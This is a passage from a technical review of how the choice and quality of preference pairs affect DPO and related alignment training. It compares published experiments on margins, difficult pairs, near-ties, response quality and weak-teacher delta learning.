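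The method is fairly robust to the choice of scorer. With SimPO on Llama, the selected third reached 27.59 on AlpacaEval when selection used scores from the reward model ArmoRM, and 16.28 when it used GPT-4's ratings. Both results are far above the uniform third's 4.90, though the one with GPT-4's ratings is below the full dataset's. On Preference-Dissection, a much smaller dataset with human labels, all the differences on AlpacaEval were below one point. When Lee and colleagues varied the selected subset of UltraFeedback from 3.3% to 50% of the data, scores kept rising with size.

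With DPO on a base Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, Deng and colleagues gained 4.28 points over uniform sampling by selecting the pairs with the largest explicit margins, while Lee and colleagues lost 4.88 by selecting those with the highest variance. The difference probably arises in part because variance has no sign, so it also selects pairs whose scores strongly contradict the label. Deng and colleagues' rule excludes those pairs, and their smaller experiment showed how harmful they are. Lin and colleagues also ignored the sign, but their reward model had already been trained on the labels of the pairs it ranked, so its scores would seldom have contradicted them strongly. The choice of scorer probably matters too. When Lee and colleagues used ArmoRM in their SimPO test, training on the high-variance third gave a score of 5.22, slightly above that of the uniform third.

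The low-variance subset's success is also weaker evidence for near-ties than it appears. As a control, Lee and colleagues took the two thirds of the data with the lowest variance and sampled half of it at random. Llama trained on this subset with DPO scored 13.73 on AlpacaEval, almost the same as with a uniform third of the whole dataset. Keeping the half with the better responses instead raised the score to 17.73, so nearly all of the gain in this setting came from response quality.

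With SimPO, neither criterion was enough alone. Models trained on the highest-quality third of the data scored 4.82 and those trained on the lowest-variance third scored 6.30, compared with 25.24 when the two criteria were combined. On MT-Bench and Evol-Instruct, each criterion alone beat uniform sampling by 6 to 10 points, and the combination did better still.

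## Whether difficult pairs help or harm

Lee and colleagues' results leave it unclear whether difficulty itself makes a pair worth keeping. Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the smallest implicit margins, while Gao and colleagues discard those pairs as too hard. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that difficult pairs do harm only when the model trains on them with the wrong loss.

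### Keeping the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues tested their rule on four datasets. SHP consists of human preferences, and the other three have labels from automated scoring. From each dataset, they kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest signed margins, as scored by a preference-tuned Llama-3 model. They then used DPO to train a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on demonstrations. Before DPO, this model had a length-controlled win rate of 2.57% on AlpacaEval 2.0. The table gives its win rates after DPO, as judged by GPT-4o.

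| Dataset | Pairs | Uniform tenth | Hardest tenth | Full dataset | Selection gain | Quantity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 16.58 | 17.92 | 17.84 | 1.34 | 1.26 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 19.60 | 20.56 | 18.13 | 0.96 | −1.47 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 17.53 | 18.41 | 18.44 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 18.57 | 19.85 | 18.74 | 1.28 | 0.17 |

A difference between two win rates of this size has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so no single gain can be distinguished from chance. But all four are positive, as are the four gains in raw win rate, which range from 0.8 to 2.0 points, so the effect is probably real but small. On every dataset, a uniformly sampled tenth gave at least 92% of the improvement from the full dataset.

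The same subsets had a larger effect when Qi and colleagues used them to train reward models from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy on RewardBench was 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than with a uniform tenth. On the reasoning questions, however, the hardest tenth did worse than a uniform tenth on three of the four datasets and worse than the full dataset on all four. On Skywork, reasoning accuracy was 61% with the hardest tenth and 84% with all the data.

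The paper reports that its selected subset beats five baselines, but one of them is the full dataset, so only four are the same size as the subset. It also reports that the subset beats the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but in the published scores, the hardest tenth beats the full dataset in 7 of 8 comparisons for chat models and 11 of 20 for reward models, or 64% overall.

Length explains part of the result. The selected responses are longer than average, and a reward model trained on the longest tenth of Skywork was 1.1 points more accurate than one trained on a uniform tenth. Training on the hardest tenth gave a gain of 4.0 points. The choice of scoring model mattered less. When a Gemma or Tülu model computed the margins instead of the Llama model, accuracy fell by about one point but stayed well above the uniform result.

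The most informative test varied the fraction of SHP that Qi and colleagues kept:

| Hardest pairs kept | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy | 62.8 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

They recommend keeping the hardest 10 to 15% of pairs. Keeping only the hardest 5% did much worse. A shortage of data is an unlikely reason, because 5% of SHP is over 19,000 pairs, and a uniform sample of about 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs gave 70.2. The pairs the method ranks as hardest seem to be bad training data, even though it is designed to find them.

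### Dropping the hardest half

Gao and colleagues tested how pairs with a high validation loss (the DPO loss on unseen pairs) affect training. They trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on Argilla-7k, a smaller and cleaner dataset. They trained each model in three ways: on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easiest to hardest, and on only the easiest 50 or 60% in random order. During each run, the reward model ArmoRM compared the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

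In the runs sorted by difficulty, win rates rose, then fell once training reached the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs lowered win rates by 9.4 points on average. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs rather than from the order. Gao and colleagues don't include a separate uniform sample, but by its midpoint a run in random order has trained on a uniform sample of half the data. The curves therefore allow a rough comparison at equal size, which favours the easy pairs.

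They then looked for an explanation of the decline. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't prevent it, which suggests that wrong labels weren't the cause. Mixing random pairs into every batch and changing the learning rate didn't prevent it either. They conclude that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity.

The reversal test rules out only that most of the hard labels are wrong, because if one in three were wrong, reversing all of them would leave two in three wrong. A better test reversed only the labels that disagreed with ArmoRM's scores, which raised length-controlled win rates by just 0.3 and 0.9 points. This is reasonable evidence that wrong labels aren't the whole problem, provided that ArmoRM's scores are accurate enough to identify them.

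The capacity explanation has some direct support. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on Argilla-7k, sorted from easy to hard. The curves they fitted to the scores peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. Whether a label is wrong doesn't depend on the model's size, so the pairs that only the larger models could use were probably labelled correctly. But larger models may tolerate wrong labels better, or place mislabelled pairs more reliably at the hard end, and either would make the peak come later.

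Gao and colleagues' full method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback in order of difficulty. Compared with DPO on all the data, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Because the baseline uses the full dataset, these differences are not selection gains, and the DPO scores come from an earlier paper by other researchers. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their method favours longer responses.

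When Pang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4.1 as the judge, Selective DPO lost its length-controlled advantage, scoring 8.85 against ordinary DPO's 9.37 on Llama and 3.91 against 5.14 on Mistral. Its raw win rate on Llama was still far higher, at 30.43 against 16.77, which suggests that much of the original gain came with longer answers.

Dropping the hard pairs also lowered Mistral's score in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 30.4 after DPO on the full dataset and 14.5 after Selective DPO. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format, but Gao and colleagues also note that many of the discarded pairs were mathematical. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6.

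### Training on near-ties with another loss

Pang and colleagues measure difficulty by subtracting GPT-4's rating of the rejected response in UltraFeedback from its rating of the chosen one, without training a model. When they trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, win rates fell as the rating gap narrowed.

One proposed explanation for the harm from difficult pairs is likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one. When the model represents the two responses similarly, an update that makes the rejected one less likely tends to make the chosen one less likely too. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) measures this similarity with the CHES score, computed from the model's internal representations. On UltraFeedback, chosen responses lost more probability in groups of pairs with higher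 scores. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely.

Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, uses a different loss for the difficult pairs. It first applies DPO to pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, from the widest gap to the narrowest. For the remaining 7,387 pairs it switches to supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one:

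$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the chosen response, and $y_{w,t}$ is the token at position $t$. This loss does not reward making any response less likely, so it avoids displacement.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard |
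|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.14 | 4.72 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.67 | 6.71 | 10.2 |

MixDPO did better than DPO on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard it did worse with Llama and about the same with Mistral. To isolate the effect of the second stage, Pang and colleagues gave three Llama models the same DPO training on the easy pairs. One then continued with DPO on the difficult pairs, one stopped, and one switched to supervised fine-tuning on them. The model given supervised fine-tuning had the highest length-controlled win rate, so the difficult pairs helped when used that way.

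The choice of pairs for the second stage matters a lot. In another run, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the data with the next-hardest tenth, so that DPO trained on the closest pairs and supervised fine-tuning on slightly clearer ones. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.42 to 8.72, below that of ordinary DPO. Because both runs used the same data and nearly the same amount of each loss, the drop is stronger evidence that DPO works poorly on near-ties than that the method is robust to noisy ratings. Pang and colleagues draw the second conclusion because the score was still close to the baselines'. Raising the threshold so that 18,653 pairs went to supervised fine-tuning also removed the advantage, with a score of 6.48.

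The evidence for displacement as the cause is weaker. Llama scored 9.37 with DPO on all the data, 8.13 when Pang and colleagues removed the tenth of pairs with the highest CHES scores, and 6.16 when they removed the top half. Removing these pairs should have helped if displacement were the main problem. Three modified losses designed to prevent displacement scored between 4.25 and 4.56. These methods may have needed different settings, but nothing in these results suggests that preventing displacement is enough.

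A simpler explanation is that a tie has no preference to learn. The closest pairs in UltraFeedback have identical ratings. In one pair, both responses replace a word with "INFUSE" and otherwise differ only in "into" and "to", and GPT-4 gave both an 8. The choice of a winner is then close to arbitrary, and DPO trains the model to separate two equally good answers. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama with DPO on 2,000 pairs with equal ratings, its length-controlled win rate fell from 3.73 to 2.68 if both responses were good and to 2.88 if both were poor, although Mistral improved slightly in both cases. MixDPO benefits from such pairs by using them as demonstrations, which shows that the chosen response is useful but is little evidence that the preference is.

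### Three causes of a small or negative margin

A low implicit margin means only that the model doesn't clearly favour the chosen response. This can happen for very different reasons, as three invented pairs show.

The first pair has a wrong label. For the prompt "How many days does a leap year have?", the chosen response is "365 days" and the rejected one is "366 days". The model has learned the correct answer and gives the pair a margin of −3.

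The second is a near-tie, with a margin of 0.1. The prompt is a request for a subject line for an email postponing Monday's meeting. The chosen response is "Monday's meeting postponed" and the rejected one is "Postponed: Monday's meeting".

In the third, the label is right but the model hasn't learned the preference. The prompt is to find the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount. The chosen response is $50 and the rejected one is $48. The model makes the common mistake of adding 20% to $40, so its margin is −3.

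The table compares several metrics on these pairs, assuming that the labeller rated each chosen response at least as high as the rejected one, as in UltraFeedback, and that a separate, accurate reward model supplies the explicit margin.

| Metric | Wrong label (leap year) | Near-tie (subject line) | Unlearned preference (shirt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed implicit margin | −3 | 0.1 | −3 |
| Validation loss | 3.05 | 0.64 | 3.05 |
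| Labeller's rating gap | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Explicit margin | −4 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Alignment potential | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| $M_{+}$ | −1 | 0.1 | 7 |

The implicit margin and the validation loss identify the near-tie but are the same for the leap-year and shirt pairs, so no rule based on either alone can keep the shirt pair and drop the leap-year pair. The labeller's rating gap can't distinguish these pairs either, because a labeller who made a mistake also rated the wrong response higher.

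The explicit margin separates all three, and so does $M_{+}$, the explicit margin minus the signed implicit one. $M_{+}$ did worse in Huang and colleagues' Zulu example, where it ranked a wrongly labelled pair near the top. The label there came from the same reward model that computed the margin, so the margin's sign always agreed with the label. If the leap-year label also came from the reward model that computed its margin, its explicit margin would be 4 and its $M_{+}$ would be 7, the same as the shirt pair's. Alignment potential ignores signs, so it can't separate these two pairs even when the reward model is independent of the labels.

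An independent reward model helps only if it scores the correct answer higher. One that also favors $48 as the cost of the shirt would flag a correct label as wrong, and this is most likely on hard questions, where correct labels are most useful. Another check is to compute the implicit margins with a larger model. If the margin is positive on the shirt pair but remains negative on the leap-year pair, the shirt label is probably correct.

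Similarity between the responses is a poor guide to the cause. All three pairs consist of nearly identical texts, but only the subject lines are equally good. In mathematics, one wrong digit can make an answer wrong. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with wider rating gaps tended to have more similar responses, as measured by an embedding model, although they suspect this result reflects a weakness in that model.

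Real data contain all three kinds. Gao and colleagues showed examples from Argilla-7k at several levels of difficulty. Around the 60% mark, where performance begins to fall, the labels were correct but the tasks were hard, such as adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one or translating Japanese into Filipino. Among the hardest pairs, some labels looked wrong. In one, the task was to add punctuation to a short text. The rejected response did only that, while the chosen one added a long passage about the scenery.

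### How much of the disagreement remains

The research groups mean different pairs by "difficult". Pang and colleagues mean near-ties, which make up about 12% of UltraFeedback. Gao and colleagues discard half of that dataset, and the discarded half must include pairs of all three kinds. MixDPO and Selective DPO conflict less than they seem to, because neither applies DPO to near-ties. Deng and colleagues' rules for selecting pairs with margins near zero performed poorly, which supports excluding near-ties from DPO.

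The pairs that Qi and colleagues describe as boundary cases are probably mostly wrong labels and preferences the scoring model has not learned, with hardly any near-ties. Their rule selects the tenth of pairs with the lowest signed margins. If the scoring model scores the rejected response higher in at least a tenth of all pairs, every selected pair has a negative margin. That is likely, since even human labellers disagree on a quarter or more of pairs.

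The results still conflict on pairs where the model contradicts the label. Qi and colleagues gained about a point by keeping them, but Deng and colleagues got a far lower win rate from training on the 3% of UltraFeedback with the most negative implicit margins than from training on a uniform sample. Subset size may explain part of the difference, because Qi and colleagues also got poor results at 5%. If wrong labels are concentrated among the most extreme pairs, they would do more damage in a small subset, because a larger one would dilute them with correct labels.

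Qi and colleagues compared directly against the opposing side, using a baseline called SDPO that they credit to Gao and colleagues. It scored no higher than uniform sampling in length-controlled win rate on any of the four datasets. But Qi and colleagues describe SDPO as selecting for large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which isn't the published method, and they kept only 10% of the data. Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few easy pairs hurts performance, so the comparison doesn't settle whether difficult pairs help or harm.

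Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured each pair's influence, meaning how closely its gradient aligns with the average gradient on a separate validation set. In two models of about a billion parameters or less, further training on the third of pairs with the lowest influence increased the loss on test pairs. Training on the third with the highest influence led to overfitting, and the middle third worked best. Influence rises with the implicit margin, so these results suggest that the hardest and easiest pairs are both less useful than those in between.

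Influence is slow to compute, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with two faster scores and keep the pairs in the middle range of both. The scores are the implicit margin and the loss difference, which is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a model trained on the validation set. The loss difference could help separate wrong labels from unlearned preferences. If the model learns percentages from the validation pairs, its loss on the shirt pair should fall, while its loss on the leap-year pair should stay high or rise.

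On AlpacaEval prompts, Llama-3.1-8B beat its starting version in 87.1% of comparisons after training on the selected 64% of UltraFeedback pairs, compared with 75.9% for a uniform sample of the same size and 78.4% for the full training set. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.5%, 64.1% and 63.9%. Selection beat uniform sampling by 7 to 11 points, a much larger gain than Qi and colleagues reported. However, the selection method scored pairs using a validation set that contained a fifth of all the labelled pairs, information that uniform sampling did not use.

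Models trained only on the discarded pairs still beat their starting versions, with win rates of 61.2% for Llama and 58.3% for Qwen. Some of these pairs were too easy and others too hard, so the result doesn't show which kind helped.

The remaining dispute is about unlearned preferences. The results with larger models suggest that a model can learn some of them, and the losses on GSM8K suggest that discarding them hurts performance. But Qi and colleagues' reward models also got worse at reasoning when trained on the hardest tenth, so keeping every contradicted pair isn't the solution. None of these groups ran a direct test, which would use an independent judge to remove the mislabeled pairs from the contradicted ones, then compare the rest with a uniform sample of the same size.

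## Changing response quality with the number of pairs fixed

A selected subset has different prompts from a uniform sample, and it may also have better chosen responses, worse rejected responses, and responses written by different models. Researchers can separate the effects of these differences by building the pairs themselves and changing one property of the responses while keeping the number of pairs, and usually the prompts, the same.

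### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

Pan and colleagues took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset. They gathered five responses to each prompt and used a Skywork reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had been fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

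In one series of runs, the rejected response was always the worst of the five, and the quality of the chosen response rose from low to best. In the other, the chosen response was always the best, and the quality of the rejected response fell from high to worst. The table shows the total change in score over each series, averaged over three training runs.

| Benchmark | Better chosen, UltraFeedback | Worse rejected, UltraFeedback | Better chosen, Open Assistant 2 | Worse rejected, Open Assistant 2 |
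|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | +10.7 | +2.9 | +5.7 | +1.3 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | +6.1 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | +3.4 | +2.3 | +1.6 | +0.1 |
| IFEval (following checkable instructions) | +0.9 | +1.4 | +5.8 | +0.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +1.1 | +1.4 | +0.9 | 0.0 |

On AlpacaEval, the quality of the chosen response mattered about four times as much as that of the rejected one. Elsewhere the difference was often smaller, and on UltraFeedback the rejected response mattered slightly more for IFEval and GSM8K. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend as the quality of the rejected response changes. On UltraFeedback, though, the AlpacaEval, MMLU and IFEval scores rose at every step as the rejected response got worse.

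Improving the chosen response while the rejected one stays the same also widens the quality gap between them, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap. Pan and colleagues therefore built six more datasets from UltraFeedback in which they also controlled the gap.

| What stayed the same | What changed, in reward points | Change in length-controlled win rate | Change per reward point |
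|---|---|---|---|
| A wide gap (about 3.5) | Both responses better by about 2.2 | +8.7 | 4.0 |
| A narrow gap (about 1.4) | Both responses better by about 3.0 | +7.1 | 2.3 |
| The chosen responses (average reward −2.98) | Gap wider by 1.6 | +1.4 | 0.9 |
| The chosen responses (average reward −3.56) | Gap wider by 3.2 | +0.8 | 0.3 |

Raising the quality of the chosen responses by one point helped several times as much as widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses by one point. Pan and colleagues also report larger effects of the gap, 3.0 and 4.6 points, in comparisons they describe as holding chosen quality constant. But the chosen responses in the wide-gap dataset scored 0.6 to 1.4 points higher, which could explain much of the gain.

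### Rejected responses from the model itself

According to Pan and colleagues' theorem, online DPO nearly reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses when those responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current model. The experimental results were consistent with this. With the best UltraFeedback responses as the chosen ones, online DPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 35.8%. On the other benchmarks, the two methods differed by less than a point.

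Ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses reached 36.5% on AlpacaEval, and supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone achieved 97% of DPO's gain. On MMLU and IFEval, supervised fine-tuning left the model slightly below its starting scores, while ordinary DPO raised them by about 3 points. Apparently, a model can learn what the AlpacaEval judge rewards from good examples alone, but other abilities benefit from contrasting good responses with bad ones.

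Including a few rejected responses from the model being trained also helped. When Pan and colleagues mixed in 10% of such on-policy data, the length-controlled win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than from varying the quality of the rejected responses across its whole range. With 20% on-policy data, the win rate was 39.2%. The gain was only about 2 points when the chosen responses were of low quality, and TruthfulQA scores fell by about 2 points when they were of high quality.

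However, taking every rejected response from the model itself can severely harm performance. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They combined its responses with those of other models in three ways, each with half the responses on-policy. The scores are averages over Arena-Hard, WildBench and LiveBench.

| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | Average score |
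|---|---|---|
| From either source | From the other source | 29.4 |
| All from the model itself | All from other models | 23.4 |
| All from other models | All from the model itself | 15.9 |

Before preference tuning, the model averaged 16.9, so the last arrangement slightly lowered its score. That arrangement closely resembles Pan and colleagues' online DPO, which worked well. The outcomes probably differ because the rejected responses in online DPO change along with the model. In a fixed dataset, the original model's style always identifies the rejected response, and DPO can keep lowering the probability of anything in that style. He and colleagues likewise suspect that the model learns a superficial shortcut. The mixed arrangement removes the shortcut because the model's own responses appear as both chosen and rejected responses.

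### Gaps, scores and prompts in AIR

He and colleagues varied other properties of the pairs. They collected responses from 17 open models, scored each response from 0 to 9 with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and trained on 30,000 pairs in each run.

Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points gave the best results, with an average score 1.3 points higher than pairs with a gap of 1 and 5.4 points higher than pairs with a gap of 4 or more. Deng et al. found that the pairs with the widest margins beat a uniform sample, but a uniform sample also contains near-ties and pairs whose responses the reward model ranks in the opposite order from the label. He et al. compared wide gaps with moderate ones, which is a harder test.

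How high the responses scored mattered more than the gap between their scores. With the distribution of gaps held constant, training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave an average 9.4 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less, and the difference on Arena-Hard was 17.1 points. This supports Pan and colleagues' finding with a different annotator, though the prompts also differed between the groups, and clear or easy prompts tend to get higher-scoring responses.

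He and colleagues tested prompts separately by having five models answer each one and computing the variance of the scores. Prompts with a variance of at most 1.5 worked better than the rest, and 2.2 points better than prompts that two language models had rated as top quality. Lee and colleagues' data map favours the same combination of high scores and low variance. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) offers the explanation that a better prompt improves the worst sampled response as well as the best one, so the gap between them narrows and the pair keeps contributing to the gradient for longer.

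Having the annotator score each response on its own led to better chat models than showing it two responses side by side, and adding detailed guidelines made the results worse. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct produced more useful labels than a specialised reward model that scored 10 points higher on RewardBench, so RewardBench accuracy is an imperfect guide to how useful an annotator's labels will be.

Finally, He and colleagues combined these choices one at a time, with 14,000 pairs at every step. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

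| Training data | Average score | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| None (before preference tuning) | 34.03 | |
| Pairs labelled by side-by-side comparison | 40.37 | 6.34 |
| Labels from scoring each response on its own | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Gaps of 2 or 3 | 42.60 | 0.45 |
| Chosen responses that score 8 or higher | 43.96 | 1.36 |
| Mix of on-policy and off-policy responses | 44.61 | 0.65 |
| Prompts with low score variance | 45.68 | 1.07 |

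The total gain over the first set of pairs is 5.31 points, of which 2.46 came from the three changes to the response pairs, 1.78 from better labels and 1.07 from better prompts. The number of pairs stayed the same, so this gain came from quality, and it is almost as large as the gain the first 14,000 pairs gave the untuned model. The gains from individual steps are less certain, because a gain of half a point could be noise and each gain depends on the steps before it.

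The improvement also varied by benchmark. Scores rose by 8.7 points on Arena-Hard and 6.8 on WildBench, where a language model judges open-ended answers. They rose by 2.3 points on LiveBench and 1.6 on the Eurus suite, which rely more on questions with definite answers.

### Why the worst of many samples makes a poor rejected response

When each on-policy pair consists of the highest- and lowest-reward responses among several samples, drawing more samples should improve the chosen response. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with UltraFeedback prompts and the reward model ArmoRM, making one pair per prompt regardless of how many responses were sampled.

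Suppose the rewards of a model's responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu = 10$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 2$. The middle columns of this table give the expected highest and lowest rewards in this hypothetical case. The last column gives the actual length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after Xiao and colleagues trained it on best-worst pairs.

| Samples per prompt | Highest reward (invented) | Lowest reward (invented) | Win rate (actual) |
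|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.3 | 7.7 | 45.23 |
| 20 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 46.88 |
| 60 | 14.6 | 5.4 | 42.98 |
| 400 | 15.9 | 4.1 | 42.01 |

The chosen responses kept improving, but the model got worse beyond 20 samples. To find out why, Xiao and colleagues picked seven responses to each prompt: the highest and lowest in reward, and those closest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. Their rule is to reject the response nearest $\mu - 2\sigma$ instead of the one with the lowest reward. In the invented case, that means rejecting a response with a reward of about 6 instead of 4.1.

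The next table gives some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. The chosen response is always the one with the highest reward.

| Rejected response | Its reward in the invented case | Win rate (actual) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 4.1 | 42.01 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 6 | 49.09 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 8 | 48.27 |
| $\mu$ | 10 | 48.21 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 12 | 42.32 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 14 | 28.42 |

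The results support a looser rule than the one Xiao and colleagues propose. Moving the rejected response between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and $\mu$ changed the win rate by less than a point, well within its margin of error. The win rate fell only when the rejected response was the very worst or almost as good as the chosen one.

This also explains why their practical version works. Estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ takes many samples, so they suggest using the worst of five random responses as the rejected response and the best of all those sampled as the chosen one. They call the rejected response a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, but under a normal distribution the worst of five averages about $\mu - 1.2\sigma$, which is still in the range where the exact choice hardly matters. With this version, win rates generally rose for all four models as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight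 drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100.

The benefit is small for the extra sampling it requires. Using 400 samples per prompt gave 49.1%, only slightly above the 48.2% that the SimPO paper reported for ordinary DPO with five samples and the same starting model. SimPO itself reached 53.7% with five samples.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the harm from using the lowest-reward response to overfitting, because training on best-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but worse chat models. They argue that the difference between the highest and lowest reward grows roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ for $n$ samples, until the logistic curve is flat and the pair provides little further training signal. This argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, but that loss depends on the implicit margin. A wide reward gap needn't mean a wide implicit margin. Still, an unusually bad response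 is probably easy to recognise, and the model may learn little about good answers by avoiding it.

When the best response was always the chosen one, changing the rejected one moved the win rate by more than 20 points here, compared with 2.9 in Pan and colleagues' experiment. The results probably differ because the experiments tested different ranges of quality. Even Pan and colleagues' "high" responses may have been far enough below the best ones to avoid the steep drop.

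### Weak responses that improve a stronger model

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference tuning on responses worse than the model's own can still help, because the difference between the paired responses (the "delta") gives the model a direction in which to improve. If so, the quality of the chosen response does not set the limit on the tuned model's quality.

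They demonstrated the effect by counting the sections with bold headings in each response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 sections per response. After supervised fine-tuning on responses with three sections, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three sections to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with three sections on both sides left it almost unchanged at 6.1. DPO pushed the model far beyond anything in the data, which is useful when the preferred responses are better but dangerous when they differ only in style.

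For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues used the 271,000 prompts from the preference tuning of Tülu 3, an openly documented chat model. Its developers had used large models to write the responses and GPT-4o to rank them. Geng and colleagues replaced both responses to each prompt with the output of small Qwen 2.5 or Llama 3.2 models and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks and, for comparison, the score of the model that wrote the chosen responses.

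| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Score of the chosen responses' writer | Score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several much stronger models | 63.0 |

The best of the weak datasets matched the original, even though GPT-4o rated its chosen responses 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original's. Labelling by size also worked about as well as using GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the size-based labels, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave 62.9.

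A simplified model shows how two poor teachers can improve a better student. Each model answers yes-or-no questions. A question is a list of numbers $x$, a model is a list of weights $\theta$, and the model answers yes when $\langle \theta, x \rangle$ is at least zero. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and the true weights $\theta^*$. The student learns to prefer the answers of teacher $\theta_c$ to those of a weaker teacher $\theta_r$. Averaged over random questions, each update moves it in the direction

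$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

If the teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, the parts of their normalised weights that point along $\theta^*$ are 0.59 and 0.31. The difference, 0.28, is positive, so the update includes a push towards $\theta^*$ even for a student who is right 80% of the time. The rest of the update reflects the teachers' errors, which are nearly unrelated to the student's errors when there are many dimensions and do little harm if training stops in time. Geng and colleagues prove that if the teachers' errors point in random directions and there are more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers improve the student.

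### Gap or absolute quality

The results of Pan and colleagues and of Geng and colleagues conflict less than their seemingly opposite summaries suggest. Both groups tuned Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and both found that poor responses can improve it. When Pan and colleagues used low-tier responses as chosen and the worst ones as rejected, the length-controlled win rate still rose from 12.7% to 25.8%. The two groups disagree about how much more the model would improve if the chosen responses were better.

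Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. Pan and colleagues found their largest effect on AlpacaEval, only one of the 11 benchmarks that Geng and colleagues averaged. Geng and colleagues' headline comparison didn't isolate the absolute quality of the chosen responses, because the weak pairs and the Tülu 3 pairs also differed in which models wrote them and in the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. The comparison shows that strong chosen responses were unnecessary in that setting, but not that their quality doesn't matter.

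Geng and colleagues' more detailed experiment is a better basis for comparison. They made 21 datasets from the same prompts by pairing responses from seven Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. The tuned model's average score rose with the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped until they were about as good as those of the model being tuned, and helped little after that. Two datasets made the model worse than before tuning. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and the 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote rejected responses that were nearly as good.

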